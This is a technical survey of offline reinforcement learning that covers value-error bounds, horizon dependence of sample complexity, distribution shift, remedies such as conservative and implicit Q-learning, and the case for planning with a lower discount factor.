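Singh and Yee (1994) derived a bound of this kind in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightening an older one by Dimitri Bertsekas, and extended it to Q-learning. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) give the bound in the form above. When the estimates are Q-values, the agent compares them without multiplying them by γ, so the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

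This result starts from the error in the finished estimates. If ε is instead the error added in every pass of value iteration, the finished estimates can be wrong by ε/(1−γ), and putting that into the formula gives

2γε/(1−γ)².

The discount horizon enters once because errors pile up in the estimates, and again because the agent acts on those estimates at every step.

A bound on the loss is useful only if it is smaller than the largest possible loss, which is 1/(1−γ) when each reward lies between 0 and 1. In the table, ε is 0.01, one percent of the largest possible reward.

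| Discount | Largest possible loss | Bound if the finished estimates are within 0.01 | Bound if every pass adds an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.98 | 19,980 |

The bound for finished estimates is informative at every discount, as long as ε is below about half of one step's largest reward. The bound for repeated errors becomes uninformative once ε reaches (1−γ)/(2γ). This threshold is 0.056 at a discount of 0.9, 0.005 at 0.99 and 0.0005 at 0.999.

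Scherrer and Lesner show that improving the bound for repeated errors requires changing the algorithm. Their example is a line of states in which the agent can move towards state 1 with no penalty or stay put and incur one. Moving is always best. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the penalty approaches 0.18 per step in states far from state 1. In each pass, they add an error of −0.01 in one state and +0.01 in the next, then shift this pair one state along the line for the next pass. The errors compound until, in a single state, staying looks exactly as good as moving. An agent that chooses to stay there does so forever and loses 1.8 in total, the full amount in the table. The example requires errors in the worst place in every pass, and Scherrer and Lesner mention a common belief that the bound is too pessimistic for practical use.

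They also found a way to remove one of the two factors. After k passes, the estimates approximate the value of following the newest greedy policy for one step, then the one before it for the next step, and so on back to the oldest. Standard practice is to run the newest policy forever, but the estimates do not describe that behavior. If the agent instead cycles through all the policies in that order, the bound approaches 2γε/(1−γ). In the example, the agent stays once, loses 0.18, and then moves, following the older policies.

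### The combination lock

Park and colleagues tested how much of this happens when neural networks learn the estimates. They used combination-lock, the line of states in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The order of the states and the correct action in each are random but fixed, so the agent has to memorise them all. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, and there is no discounting, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … then equals the number of chained backups, so it has no upper limit.

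Researchers compared deep Q-networks with backup lengths of 1 and 64 on combination-lock tasks with 256 to 4,096 states. On the longest lock, a chain of about 4,000 estimates links the first state to the goal for the one-step learner, compared with about 64 for the 64-step learner. Both trained offline for 5 million updates, each on data that evenly covered the cases it needed to learn. The one-step learner's data sampled all state-action pairs uniformly, while the 64-step learner's data consisted of segments with 64 correct or 64 wrong actions in a row.

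The one-step learner's success rate fell faster as the horizon grew. The two learners had similar errors against their own training targets, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap widened with distance from the goal. A designer who watches only the training error would miss this problem, because each estimate can agree well with its neighbour while the estimates as a whole move away from the true values. Both learners already used double Q-learning, so this standard correction for overestimation was not enough.

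Park and colleagues then varied the network's size, the learning rate and how quickly the target network follows the trained one. None of these changes helped the one-step learner much, while the 64-step learner did far better with the default network. They concede that one-step learning might still succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, and conclude only that it scales poorly with the horizon. Their much larger robotics experiments also suggest this.

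Half of the 64-step segments contain only correct actions, so their summed rewards match what a perfect agent would collect. This is rare in ordinary logs, so the design favours long backups. The experiment is good evidence that chaining neural network estimates adds substantial error, but it does not show how well long backups cope with imperfect data.

### Does error have to grow with the horizon?

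If the estimates were stored in a table, one-step backups would solve the combination lock exactly, as they do the corridor, because the data contain every state-action pair and nothing is random. The growth in error that Park and colleagues measured comes from training a network on moving targets, and neither the task nor a shortage of data makes it unavoidable.

Theorists have asked a related question about data: does a longer task need more of them? The standard result suggests that it does. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, list it as background to their own work. With S states, A actions and a simulator that can sample any state-action pair, finding a policy within ε of the best takes about

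SA/(ε²(1−γ)³)

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in the worst case. Going from a discount of 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by a thousand.

Much of that growth comes from the units used to measure error and data. The largest possible return, 1/(1−γ), grows with the horizon, so a fixed error ε becomes a smaller fraction of it. Setting ε as a fixed fraction of the largest return removes two of the three factors of 1/(1−γ). Counting data in runs of about 1/(1−γ) steps instead of single samples removes the third. The requirement is then roughly SA/ε² runs at any horizon, where ε is now the fraction.

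In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that, even in these fairer units, the number of runs must grow in proportion to the task length H. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted this with an algorithm that needs a number of runs that grows only with powers of log H. Lengthening the task from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the bound on that number by less than eight.

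The algorithm achieves this without Bellman backups. It starts with a finite list of policies certain to include a near-optimal one for any problem of the given size, and estimates the average total reward of each. To avoid running each policy separately, it stores the observed outcomes for each state-action pair and assembles new runs from them, using each stored outcome at most once per run. It returns to the environment only when too many assembled runs fail for lack of stored outcomes. That happens only when the policy visits some pair at least twice as often as the earlier policies did. No run can visit a pair more than H times, so the number of doublings for each pair is about log H. The final estimates are averages over complete runs, so errors don't build up from one estimate to the next.

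This result depends on several assumptions. The states and actions must be few enough to list. Rewards cannot be negative, and their total over a run cannot exceed 1. The transition probabilities must be the same at every step, so that one observation of a state-action pair applies to the whole run. The learner also chooses its own runs, unlike an offline learner.

Later work removed H altogether. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose number of runs does not depend on H at all, although it grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, bound the total reward that a learner gives up over K runs, compared with the best policy, by about

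√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is also the best possible rate for choosing among actions when nothing carries over from one choice to the next. In that limited sense, long tasks are no harder than one-step tasks.

The second term keeps the bound far from practical use. For the corridor, with eleven states and two actions, S⁸A³ is about 1.7 billion. A learner cannot lose more than 1 per run, so the bound gives a designer no information until the learner has completed more than 1.7 billion runs.

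The theory is also hard to apply to neural networks. The tabular algorithms count visits to each state-action pair, but a robot or a game player may never see the same state twice. The algorithm by Wang, Du and colleagues also has to evaluate a list of policies that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. And the theory concerns errors from too little data, whereas the one-step learner on the combination lock failed even with all the data it needed.

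The closest result to the offline setting with large state spaces is model-based. In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fit a transition model to logged runs by maximum likelihood, keep all the models that fit nearly as well, and choose a policy by planning pessimistically within that set. With a finite set of candidate models, the gap to a good comparison policy does not depend on the task length at all, though it does depend on how well the data cover that policy's states and actions. The guarantee also requires the true model to be among the candidates, which nobody can promise for a neural network trained on robot data. It does not extend to methods that learn values without a model, and they leave open how to do the planning with a practical amount of computation. Park and colleagues, who know of the horizon-free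 results, end their paper by asking whether the same principle can work in deep reinforcement learning.

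## Distribution shift: acting on values that the data do not support

The calculations so far assumed that every backup has an error of about the same size, but an offline learner cannot rely on that. If an action never occurs in the log, its estimate can be wrong by any amount, and backups then copy the error into estimates that the log supports well.

Suppose every run in a log of the bad corridor left at s4 or earlier. The log includes runs that left at s4 and earned nothing, but none that went on from there. A neural network still returns some value for going on at s4, say 2. Because the log contains the steps from s0 to s4, four ordinary backups carry that value to the start, where waiting now looks worth 0.99⁴ · 2, or about 1.92. The agent waits and gets 0.46 instead of 1. As on the combination lock, the training error does not reveal the mistake.

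### Unlogged actions and unfamiliar states

Two kinds of distribution shift occur in this run. Action shift occurs at s4, a state in the log, where the agent chooses an action that the log lacks. State shift follows when that action takes the agent to s5, which no logged run reached, and it has to choose its next action using estimates that no data trained.

During training, only action shift affects the value estimates. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that every backup uses a next state s′ from the log but a next action a′ from the learned policy. State shift occurs later, when the finished policy runs.

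The shift also widens with each step. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of departing from the logged behaviour at each step and never returns. After 10 steps, 40% of its runs have left the logged path, and after 50 steps 92% have. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) uses a general bound on this drift. If the action probabilities of two policies differ by at most some amount in every state, the distributions of states they visit differ by at most γ/(1−γ) times that amount. With a discount of 0.9, a 1% difference in actions allows a 9% difference in states. With 0.99 it allows a 99% difference, which leaves almost no guaranteed overlap.

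An agent that could still act would correct the mistake by walking to the end once, losing 0.54. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that such overestimates can help an agent that collects its own data, since they lead it to places it has rarely tried. Offline, no observation corrects the invented 2, and more training only fits the other estimates to it more closely. The upward bias of the maximum makes the overestimation worse.

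### The founding experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem extrapolation error: a learner assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that its data lack. They trained DDPG, a relative of deep Q-networks for continuous actions in which a second network learns to output the action with the highest estimate. The task was Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and the learner never touched the environment. It worked from three datasets, each from a million steps:

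- everything that another DDPG agent experienced while it learned with heavy random noise in its actions, which gave a wide variety of states and actions;
- the experience of a DDPG agent with lighter noise, which the offline learner received at the same time as that agent did;
- the runs of a fully trained expert.

The offline learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data in all three cases, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second dataset gives the most telling comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and differed only in which one chose the actions. The learner still did worse in every trial. On the expert's data, the learner quickly moved to actions that the expert never took, because it estimated their values to be higher.

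In 2019, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues traced how the error spreads through backups and called it bootstrapping error. A backup that takes its maximum over actions missing from the data brings in errors that training never reduces. They trained soft actor-critic, another method for continuous actions, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative while the value estimates grew to very large positive numbers. Larger datasets did not help, which fits this explanation because more runs from the same expert add few new actions.

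They then compared methods on a million steps each of random, mediocre and near-optimal data. An ordinary actor-critic method often did well on the random data, where every action is equally likely, but failed on the near-optimal data, which contain no mistakes to learn from. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2019 comparison on Atari games, the algorithms of the time did worse than the single policy that had produced their data. Of these, the methods with the steadiest value estimates did best.

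### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient puts a number on the shift. If dπ(s, a) is the share of a good policy's steps in which it takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the share of logged steps with that pair, the coefficient is

C = max dπ(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all pairs (s, a).

It is 1 if the good policy produced the data. Theorists often call it the concentrability coefficient.

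The classical bound, 2γε/(1−γ)², takes ε to be the worst error anywhere, which nobody can check from a log. The 2019 analysis by Kumar and colleagues replaces it with the average error on the logged states. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then at most

C · ε · γ/(1−γ)² + b/(1−γ).

C here has to cover every sequence of policies that the backups may use, while b measures how much is lost by ruling policies out and is zero if the optimal policy is still allowed. Allowing more policies lowers b and raises C.

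A bound by Hu and colleagues shows how much data this can require. For an algorithm that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and learns from N logged steps, the loss is at most proportional to √(C/N)/(1−γ)², ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. Keeping this bound fixed therefore takes data in proportion to C/(1−γ)⁴. Doubling the coefficient C doubles the data required, and raising the discount γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten thousand. Less data may be enough in practice, since the bound is an upper limit on the loss.

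The formula treats coverage and horizon as separate factors, but in practice a longer horizon can also worsen coverage, most clearly with random data.

### Random data: every action, but few deep states

At each state in the corridor, a random policy continues half the time. Of 10,000 random runs, about 5,000 reach s1, 2,500 reach s2 and 10 reach s10. Together the runs contain about 20,000 steps. The best policy takes ten steps, so each is again a tenth of its total. The ratio for continuing at a state is the product of two factors, one for reaching the state and one for choosing the action there.

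| State | Random runs that reach it | Ratio for the state | Ratio for the action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| s1 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| s5 | 312 | 6.4 | 2 | 12.8 |
| s9 | 20 | 102 | 2 | 205 |

Random data thus have almost no action shift, which is consistent with the good results of the ordinary actor-critic method in 2019. State shift, however, doubles with every step, so the coefficient is 205 for this corridor and about 105,000 for one twice as long. Ten runs that reach the end are plenty for a table of estimates when each step's outcome is not random, because one example of each step is enough. In a corridor of thirty steps, 10,000 random runs would have about one chance in 100,000 of including a run that reaches the end.

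A cleverer logging policy would not solve this in general. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who must fix the logging policy before any data arrive. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, even the best choice can need on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. The corridor shows why. If the designer does not know which of the two actions leads on, then for any fixed policy there is an arrangement in which the right action has a probability of at most one half in every state. At most one run in 1,024 then reaches s10. Methods that choose each action in the light of earlier data escape the exponential. Starting from a policy that is already nearly optimal does not, if the data collection is still fixed in advance. Nor do Xiao and colleagues expect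 pessimism to help much in the worst case. They also warn that the promising results in offline learning came almost always from data that a noisy version of a near-optimal policy had produced.

These are worst cases, and a random policy does better in tasks where random actions reach useful states. The exponent is also the smaller of two numbers, one set by the horizon and the other by the number of states, so a long task with few states remains tractable.

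### Reweighting whole runs

Using only complete logged runs avoids backups, and with them the unlogged actions in their targets. At each step of a run, importance sampling divides the probability of the logged action under the policy being evaluated by its probability under the behaviour policy, and the product of these ratios is the run's weight. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, but few runs have enough weight to affect it much.

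If a policy that chooses between two actions at random collects the data, on average only one episode in 1,048,576 will match a fixed 20-step plan. A matching episode has importance weight 2²⁰, and every other episode has weight 0. A log of a million episodes would probably contain one match or none.

The ten-step walk in the good corridor is a milder case. About ten of the 10,000 random runs match it, each with a weight of 1,024. The estimate of its value averages 2.74, but has a standard deviation of about 0.88 because the number of matches varies by chance. Backups on the same log give exactly 2.74 from a single complete run, because they combine steps from different runs. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs would remove the noise here, but it generally introduces some bias.

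*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in the hospital records of 19,275 people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the only reward came at the end, based on whether the patient survived. An ordinary learning algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Physicians had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm rated the rarely tried alternative higher, which is the same error as in the truncated corridor log.

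Importance sampling could not show whether the learned policy was good. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had received exactly the treatments it recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 for all patients, so the test gave little information about long illnesses. Even a policy that always took the physicians' most common action matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 intervals. One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because untreated patients were less ill to begin with. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to check how many patients' records contribute to the estimate and to keep learned policies close to what physicians already do.

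### Good features do not replace coverage

Networks generalise, so a learner may not need every state-action pair in its log. One might hope that data covering every relevant feature would do. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that in long tasks this can fail badly. Their premises are generous to the learner:

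- It has d numerical features for each state-action pair, and the true Q-values of every policy are exactly a weighted sum of them.
- At every step of the task, the data cover all directions in the space of features as evenly as possible. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is 1/d, the highest value it can have.

Even so, in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value in an H-step task to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

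With d = 8, each step of the construction has four ordinary states and one special state, and the data cover only the ordinary ones. The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features. Since values are weighted sums of features, the special state is worth twice as much as an ordinary one. One of the two actions always leads to the next step's special state, so values double with each step back from the end.

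The learner sees rewards only at the last step, where each ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with nearly equal probability. In a 20-step task, the policy's value is 0 if the two rewards are equally likely and 1 if their average is one millionth. Telling these cases apart takes on the order of 4²⁰ observed rewards, or about a trillion.

Each backup here doubles the old error, because it extrapolates from the ordinary states to the special one, whereas in the corridor old errors shrank as they moved back. Wang, Foster and Kakade also give an upper bound on the error of estimates from repeated backups, which includes a product of shift factors, one for each step. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step gives a product of about 117, and a factor of 2 gives about 10¹⁵. With a single step, the problem disappears and ordinary regression succeeds with modest data.

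The result also applies to choosing a policy. Suppose the first action either ends the task with a reward of 0.5 or leads into the hard problem. This is the same choice as at the entrance to the corridor, and to make it well the learner has to know whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1.

The exponential lower bound does not apply to a table of estimates, which has one feature for each state-action pair, so data that cover the features also cover the pairs. It also does not apply if the data are close to what the policy would produce, or if the features satisfy a stronger condition called completeness, meaning that a backup of any weighted sum of the features is again such a sum. Neither condition is easy to verify for a neural network. The bound comes from a worst-case construction whose data need not come from running any policy. For data from a fixed policy, Wang, Foster and Kakade prove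 a similar result under a weaker assumption about the features.

### What the remedies do to the backup

The main remedies all change which next-action values reach the target. The most direct is a behaviour constraint, which restricts the maximum to actions that the log contains:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ that the log contains in s′.

In the truncated corridor log, the only logged action at s4 is to leave, so waiting is worth 0 and the agent exits. Exiting is right in the bad corridor but loses 1.74 in the good one. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when values are stored in a table, the log contains complete runs and the environment has no randomness, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every logged state. Such a policy follows only logged steps, so it also avoids state shift. Their version for continuous actions, batch-constrained Q-learning,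 trains a second network to propose actions like those in the data. This method matched or beat the behaviour policy on all their tasks.

Staying close to the data can also limit what a policy learns. If the behaviour policy was random, a policy that imitates its probabilities also acts at random, and batch-constrained Q-learning failed on the random datasets of 2019. BEAR, proposed by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, instead allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold. It learned from random, mediocre and near-optimal data. Their theorem bounds the coverage coefficient, but the bound still contains 1/(1−γ) and the inverse of the fraction of the data that comes from the least-visited state an allowed policy can reach. In the corridor with random data, that fraction halves with every step.

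Conservative Q-learning keeps the ordinary target and adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty pushes down the estimates of actions that the learned policy prefers and pushes up those of logged actions. With a table, the estimate settles at

target − α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where π is the learned policy, β the behaviour policy and α the strength of the penalty. An action that π takes more often than β did is marked down, and later backups pass the markdown on. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is at most its true value in every logged state.

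The reduction in value accumulates with the horizon, as errors do. On random corridor data it is α per step for any fixed plan, so the ten-step walk loses 9.56α and exiting loses only α. By these lowered values, an agent in the good corridor would exit once α exceeded about 0.2. If the agent that produced the data had instead kept walking 90% of the time, the walk would lose only about 1.06α and exiting would lose 9α. An agent trained on those data would keep walking in the good corridor at any α, but it would also keep walking in the bad one once α exceeded about 0.07. The penalty therefore favours the most common actions in the data, including mistakes. This fits the experiments in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where conservative Q-learning did worse on two robot tasks as the share of random samples in the expert data rose.

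Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov and colleagues, never uses value estimates for unlogged actions. It fits a value V(s) to each state from the estimates for the logged actions, weighting errors so that V(s) leans towards the higher estimates. A setting τ controls this weighting. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is a plain average, which evaluates the behaviour policy, and as τ nears 1, V(s) approaches the estimate for the best logged action. The backup then uses r + γV(s′).

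In the good corridor with random data, half the logged actions at each state leave the corridor for a reward of 0, so the fitted value is τ times the estimated value of continuing. Nine such states lie between waiting and R, so the estimated value of waiting is 2.74 · τ⁹. This is 1.06 for τ = 0.9, just enough to wait, and 0.37 for τ = 0.8, which is too little. With τ = 0.9, the caution has the same effect here as lowering the discount to 0.99 · 0.9 = 0.891, slightly above the threshold of 0.885 found earlier. Hu and colleagues prove a converse, that a lower guidance discount is a form of pessimism.

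All three remedies address action shift. They limit state shift only to the extent that keeping to logged actions keeps the agent in logged states. None removes the powers of 1/(1−γ) from the bounds. Pessimism does relax the coverage requirement, since pessimistic methods need data that cover one good policy, while older guarantees needed data that covered every policy.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still trace overestimation to actions in the training target that are missing from the data. Their method trains two value networks and uses the gap between them to measure uncertainty. It then shifts the next action slightly towards nearby actions with a high estimate and a small gap. Adding this step improved two existing offline methods on a standard set of benchmark tasks. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues had tried choosing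 the actions on which four or ten networks agreed most. This steadied the estimates but did not keep the policy close to the expert's actions.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the excess caution of conservative Q-learning. They keep its penalty but replace the one-step target with a weighted average of backups of every length along the logged run. The estimates then approach the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. Because this target contains fewer unlogged actions, a mild penalty is enough. The method consistently beat one-step baselines on the benchmark tasks. It also converges faster. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, each update multiplies old errors by about 0.91 instead of 0.99. The drawback depends on the data. In the good corridor with random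 data, the mixture continues only 55% of the time at each state, so waiting looks worth about 0.01 and the agent exits.

The clearest theoretical progress on long horizons concerns tasks without a discount, where the agent maximises its average reward per step forever. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) gives a pessimistic tabular algorithm whose guarantee depends only on the good policy. The guarantee replaces the horizon with the spread of long-run advantage between that policy's states and the time the policy takes to reach the states where it settles.

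The guarantee also needs data from states that the good policy only passes through. Suppose s10 gave a reward at every step forever. The good policy would spend a vanishing share of its time in the corridor, so a coverage coefficient based on long-run shares would not reflect whether the data covered it. Yet an agent could not learn how to reach s10 from data collected only there. Zurek and colleagues prove that a learner needs data from such states, but only a bounded amount, however precise the final policy has to be.

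## Why a discount factor below the true one can give a better policy

When every backup added an error of +0.1, the corridor agent that planned with the evaluation discount of 0.99 chose wrongly in the bad corridor, while an agent with a guidance discount of 0.9 chose correctly in both corridors. Those errors were picked for the example, but the general claim is that an agent learning from limited data often gets a better policy, judged by the evaluation discount, if it plans with a lower one. Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer made an early version of this argument in 2008 for errors from approximating the values. Jiang and colleagues extended it in 2015 to errors from having too little data.

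A designer who wants to use this offline needs four premises:

1. Estimation error grows with the guidance discount.
2. Lowering the discount saves more through smaller errors than it loses through short-sightedness.
3. One discount suits every state.
4. The designer can choose that discount from the log, without trying out the policy.

The evidence is strongest for the first.

### Estimation error grows with the discount

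Each backup multiplies the error in the estimate it uses by γ, so errors build up more when γ is higher. Jiang and colleagues add an explanation from supervised learning, which fits models to labelled examples. A very flexible model can overfit a small dataset, fitting its noise as well as its real pattern, and then do badly on new examples. The usual remedy is to restrict the learner to a smaller set of models. Jiang and colleagues argue that a low guidance discount similarly restricts the agent to a smaller set of policies.

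Their agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities, for which it has n samples of each state-action pair. It computes the best policy for the estimated model under the guidance discount and then follows that policy in the real environment. Errors in the model can make a bad policy look best, but only if some set of transition probabilities would make it best. Jiang and colleagues prove the following about the policies that could win in this way:

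- At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, as long as each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, unless the agent can collect the highest reward in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

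The largest reward in the good corridor is 3. Even if waiting led to a reward of 3 at every later step, it would be worth 3γ/(1−γ), which is less than the 1 for exiting whenever γ is below 0.25. With γ that low, the agent won't choose to wait, however wrong its estimated transition probabilities are.

The proof that the set never shrinks as γ increases works by slowing the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 for some transition probabilities. Let the agent stay where it is with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise move as before. With γ = 0.99, every policy in the slowed environment is worth exactly ten times what it was worth before, so the same policy is still optimal.

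The theorem does not show how fast the set grows between the two extremes. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this growth for random tasks with ten states and two actions. They generated transition probabilities until 5,000 samples in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number of optimal policies found rose gradually from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99, roughly as 11e^γ − 10. Random transition probabilities apparently seldom make an unusual policy optimal, so the theorem's count of hundreds overstates how many policies the planner chooses among in such tasks.

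### What the bound says

Jiang and colleagues combine the two effects of the discount in one bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is at most

Rmax · (γeval−γ) / ((1−γeval)(1−γ)) + (2Rmax/(1−γ)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) ),

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The left-hand term is the familiar limit on what a lower discount can cost, and it falls as γ rises.

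The right-hand term bounds the loss caused by errors in the model, and it rises with γ. Its derivation has four steps. The agent's loss is at most twice the largest error in the model's value for any policy in the set. That error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest error in a single backup. Each backup averages n samples of a quantity between 0 and Rmax/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average is likely to be from its true value. This bound has to hold for every state, action and policy in the set at once, so the number of these combinations appears inside the logarithm.

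The table uses an example with ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 samples of each state-action pair, δ = 0.05 and an evaluation discount of 0.99. It counts all 1,024 policies at every discount, which slightly overstates the error term at low discounts.

| Guidance discount | Limit on loss from short-sightedness | Limit on loss from model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 0.2 | 99.2 |
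| 0.5 | 98.0 | 0.7 | 98.7 |
| 0.67 | 97.0 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 16.5 | 106.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,650 | 1,650 |

The total is lowest at a discount near 0.67, but the largest possible loss in this problem is 100, so a guarantee of 98.5 is almost uninformative. The bound shows only the direction of the effect. The discount horizon that minimizes it grows in proportion to √n, so four times as many samples double the horizon. Here that horizon starts at three steps and doesn't reach the horizon of the evaluation discount until the agent has about 1.1 million samples of every state-action pair.

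The number of policies also matters less in this formula than the analogy with supervised learning suggests. It appears inside a logarithm, so going from one policy to 1,024 raises the error term by only 43%. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the same term by 10,000 through the factor 1/(1−γ)². Most of the rise in error as γ increases therefore comes from larger returns and accumulated error.

Jiang and colleagues also give a version that does not assume known rewards. It replaces the count of policies with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They did not prove that this complexity grows with the discount factor, but on average it did across 10,000 random tasks.

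### When the saving exceeds the loss

Because the bound is so loose, the case for the second premise depends on experiments. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions. Each state-action pair could lead to five of the states, with random probabilities, and had a random average reward between 0 and 1. A random policy generated the data in ten-step runs from random starting states. The agent estimated both rewards and transitions from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, planned with discounts from 0 to 0.99, and was scored with a discount of 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 datasets for each task and data size.

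On a typical task, the loss plotted against the guidance discount was U-shaped, with its lowest point well below 0.99. More data lowered the whole curve and moved the lowest point to a higher discount. Averaged over all tasks, the best discount rose with the number of runs but was still only about 0.65 or less with 50 runs, which is a discount horizon of under three steps. The best discount and the amount of data were positively correlated in nearly every task. Fifty runs contain about 25 samples of each state-action pair. Using the bound to choose the discount with so few samples would give 0, so the bound is too pessimistic even about which discount is best.

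These tasks suit a short horizon. Every action moves the agent at random to one of half the states, so the effect of a choice fades within a few steps and an agent that ignores later rewards loses little. In the corridor, by contrast, one choice decides a reward that arrives with the tenth action. At a discount of 0.6, an agent would value waiting in the good corridor at 0.03 and would exit.

Smaller error also does not always mean fewer mistakes. If each backup in the corridor adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1, the total error at s0 has a standard deviation of 0.30 under a discount of 0.99. The agent then almost never makes a mistake in the good corridor and wrongly waits in the bad one about 4% of the time. A discount of 0.9 cuts the standard deviation to 0.22 and nearly eliminates mistakes in the bad corridor. But it also shrinks the advantage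 of waiting in the good corridor from 1.74 to 0.16, so the agent wrongly exits there about 23% of the time. If the two corridors are equally common, the lower discount raises the agent's average loss from about 0.01 to 0.20.

The lower discount reduced the error by 29%, but it also reduced the difference the agent needed to detect by 91%. It did better in the earlier example because every error there inflated the value of the late reward. Offline learners are prone to such errors because the maximum in the backup tends to select overestimates and no new experience corrects them. The case for a lower discount is therefore stronger offline than in the corridor with random errors, but only if the errors are mostly overestimates or late rewards matter little.

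Experiments with neural networks also link the best discount to the amount of data. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) trained simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, using at most 200,000 steps of experience per agent. They scored the agents on total undiscounted reward. Discounts of about 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps, and lower discounts generally did better with fewer steps, though the pattern varied widely between robots. These agents collected their own data, so the results apply to offline learning only by analogy.

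Planning as if the agent will sometimes act at random can also give this benefit. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped loss on random tasks, then tried planning with the full discount while assuming the agent would take a random action with probability ε at each step. Intermediate values of ε did best, and the best value fell as data accumulated. The curves were nearly a mirror image of those for the discount. The upper limit on the loss from assuming random actions is almost identical to the limit on the loss from lowering the discount from γ to γ(1−ε).

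Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern for lookahead depth. They tested UCT, a tree-search program, on a problem in which a simulated robot looks for valuable rocks. The program had an accurate simulator but could do only a limited number of simulated runs per decision. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of runs went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. A deeper search spreads the same number of runs over many more possible futures, so its estimate of each is less accurate.

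### Offline learning and pessimism

Hu and colleagues extend the argument to fixed datasets. They add the bound on the loss from short-sightedness to the coverage bound for a pessimistic learner. Ignoring logarithms, the sum is lowest at a discount horizon proportional to √(N/C), where N is the number of logged steps and C is the coverage coefficient. Quadrupling the data doubles the recommended horizon, and quadrupling the coefficient halves it.

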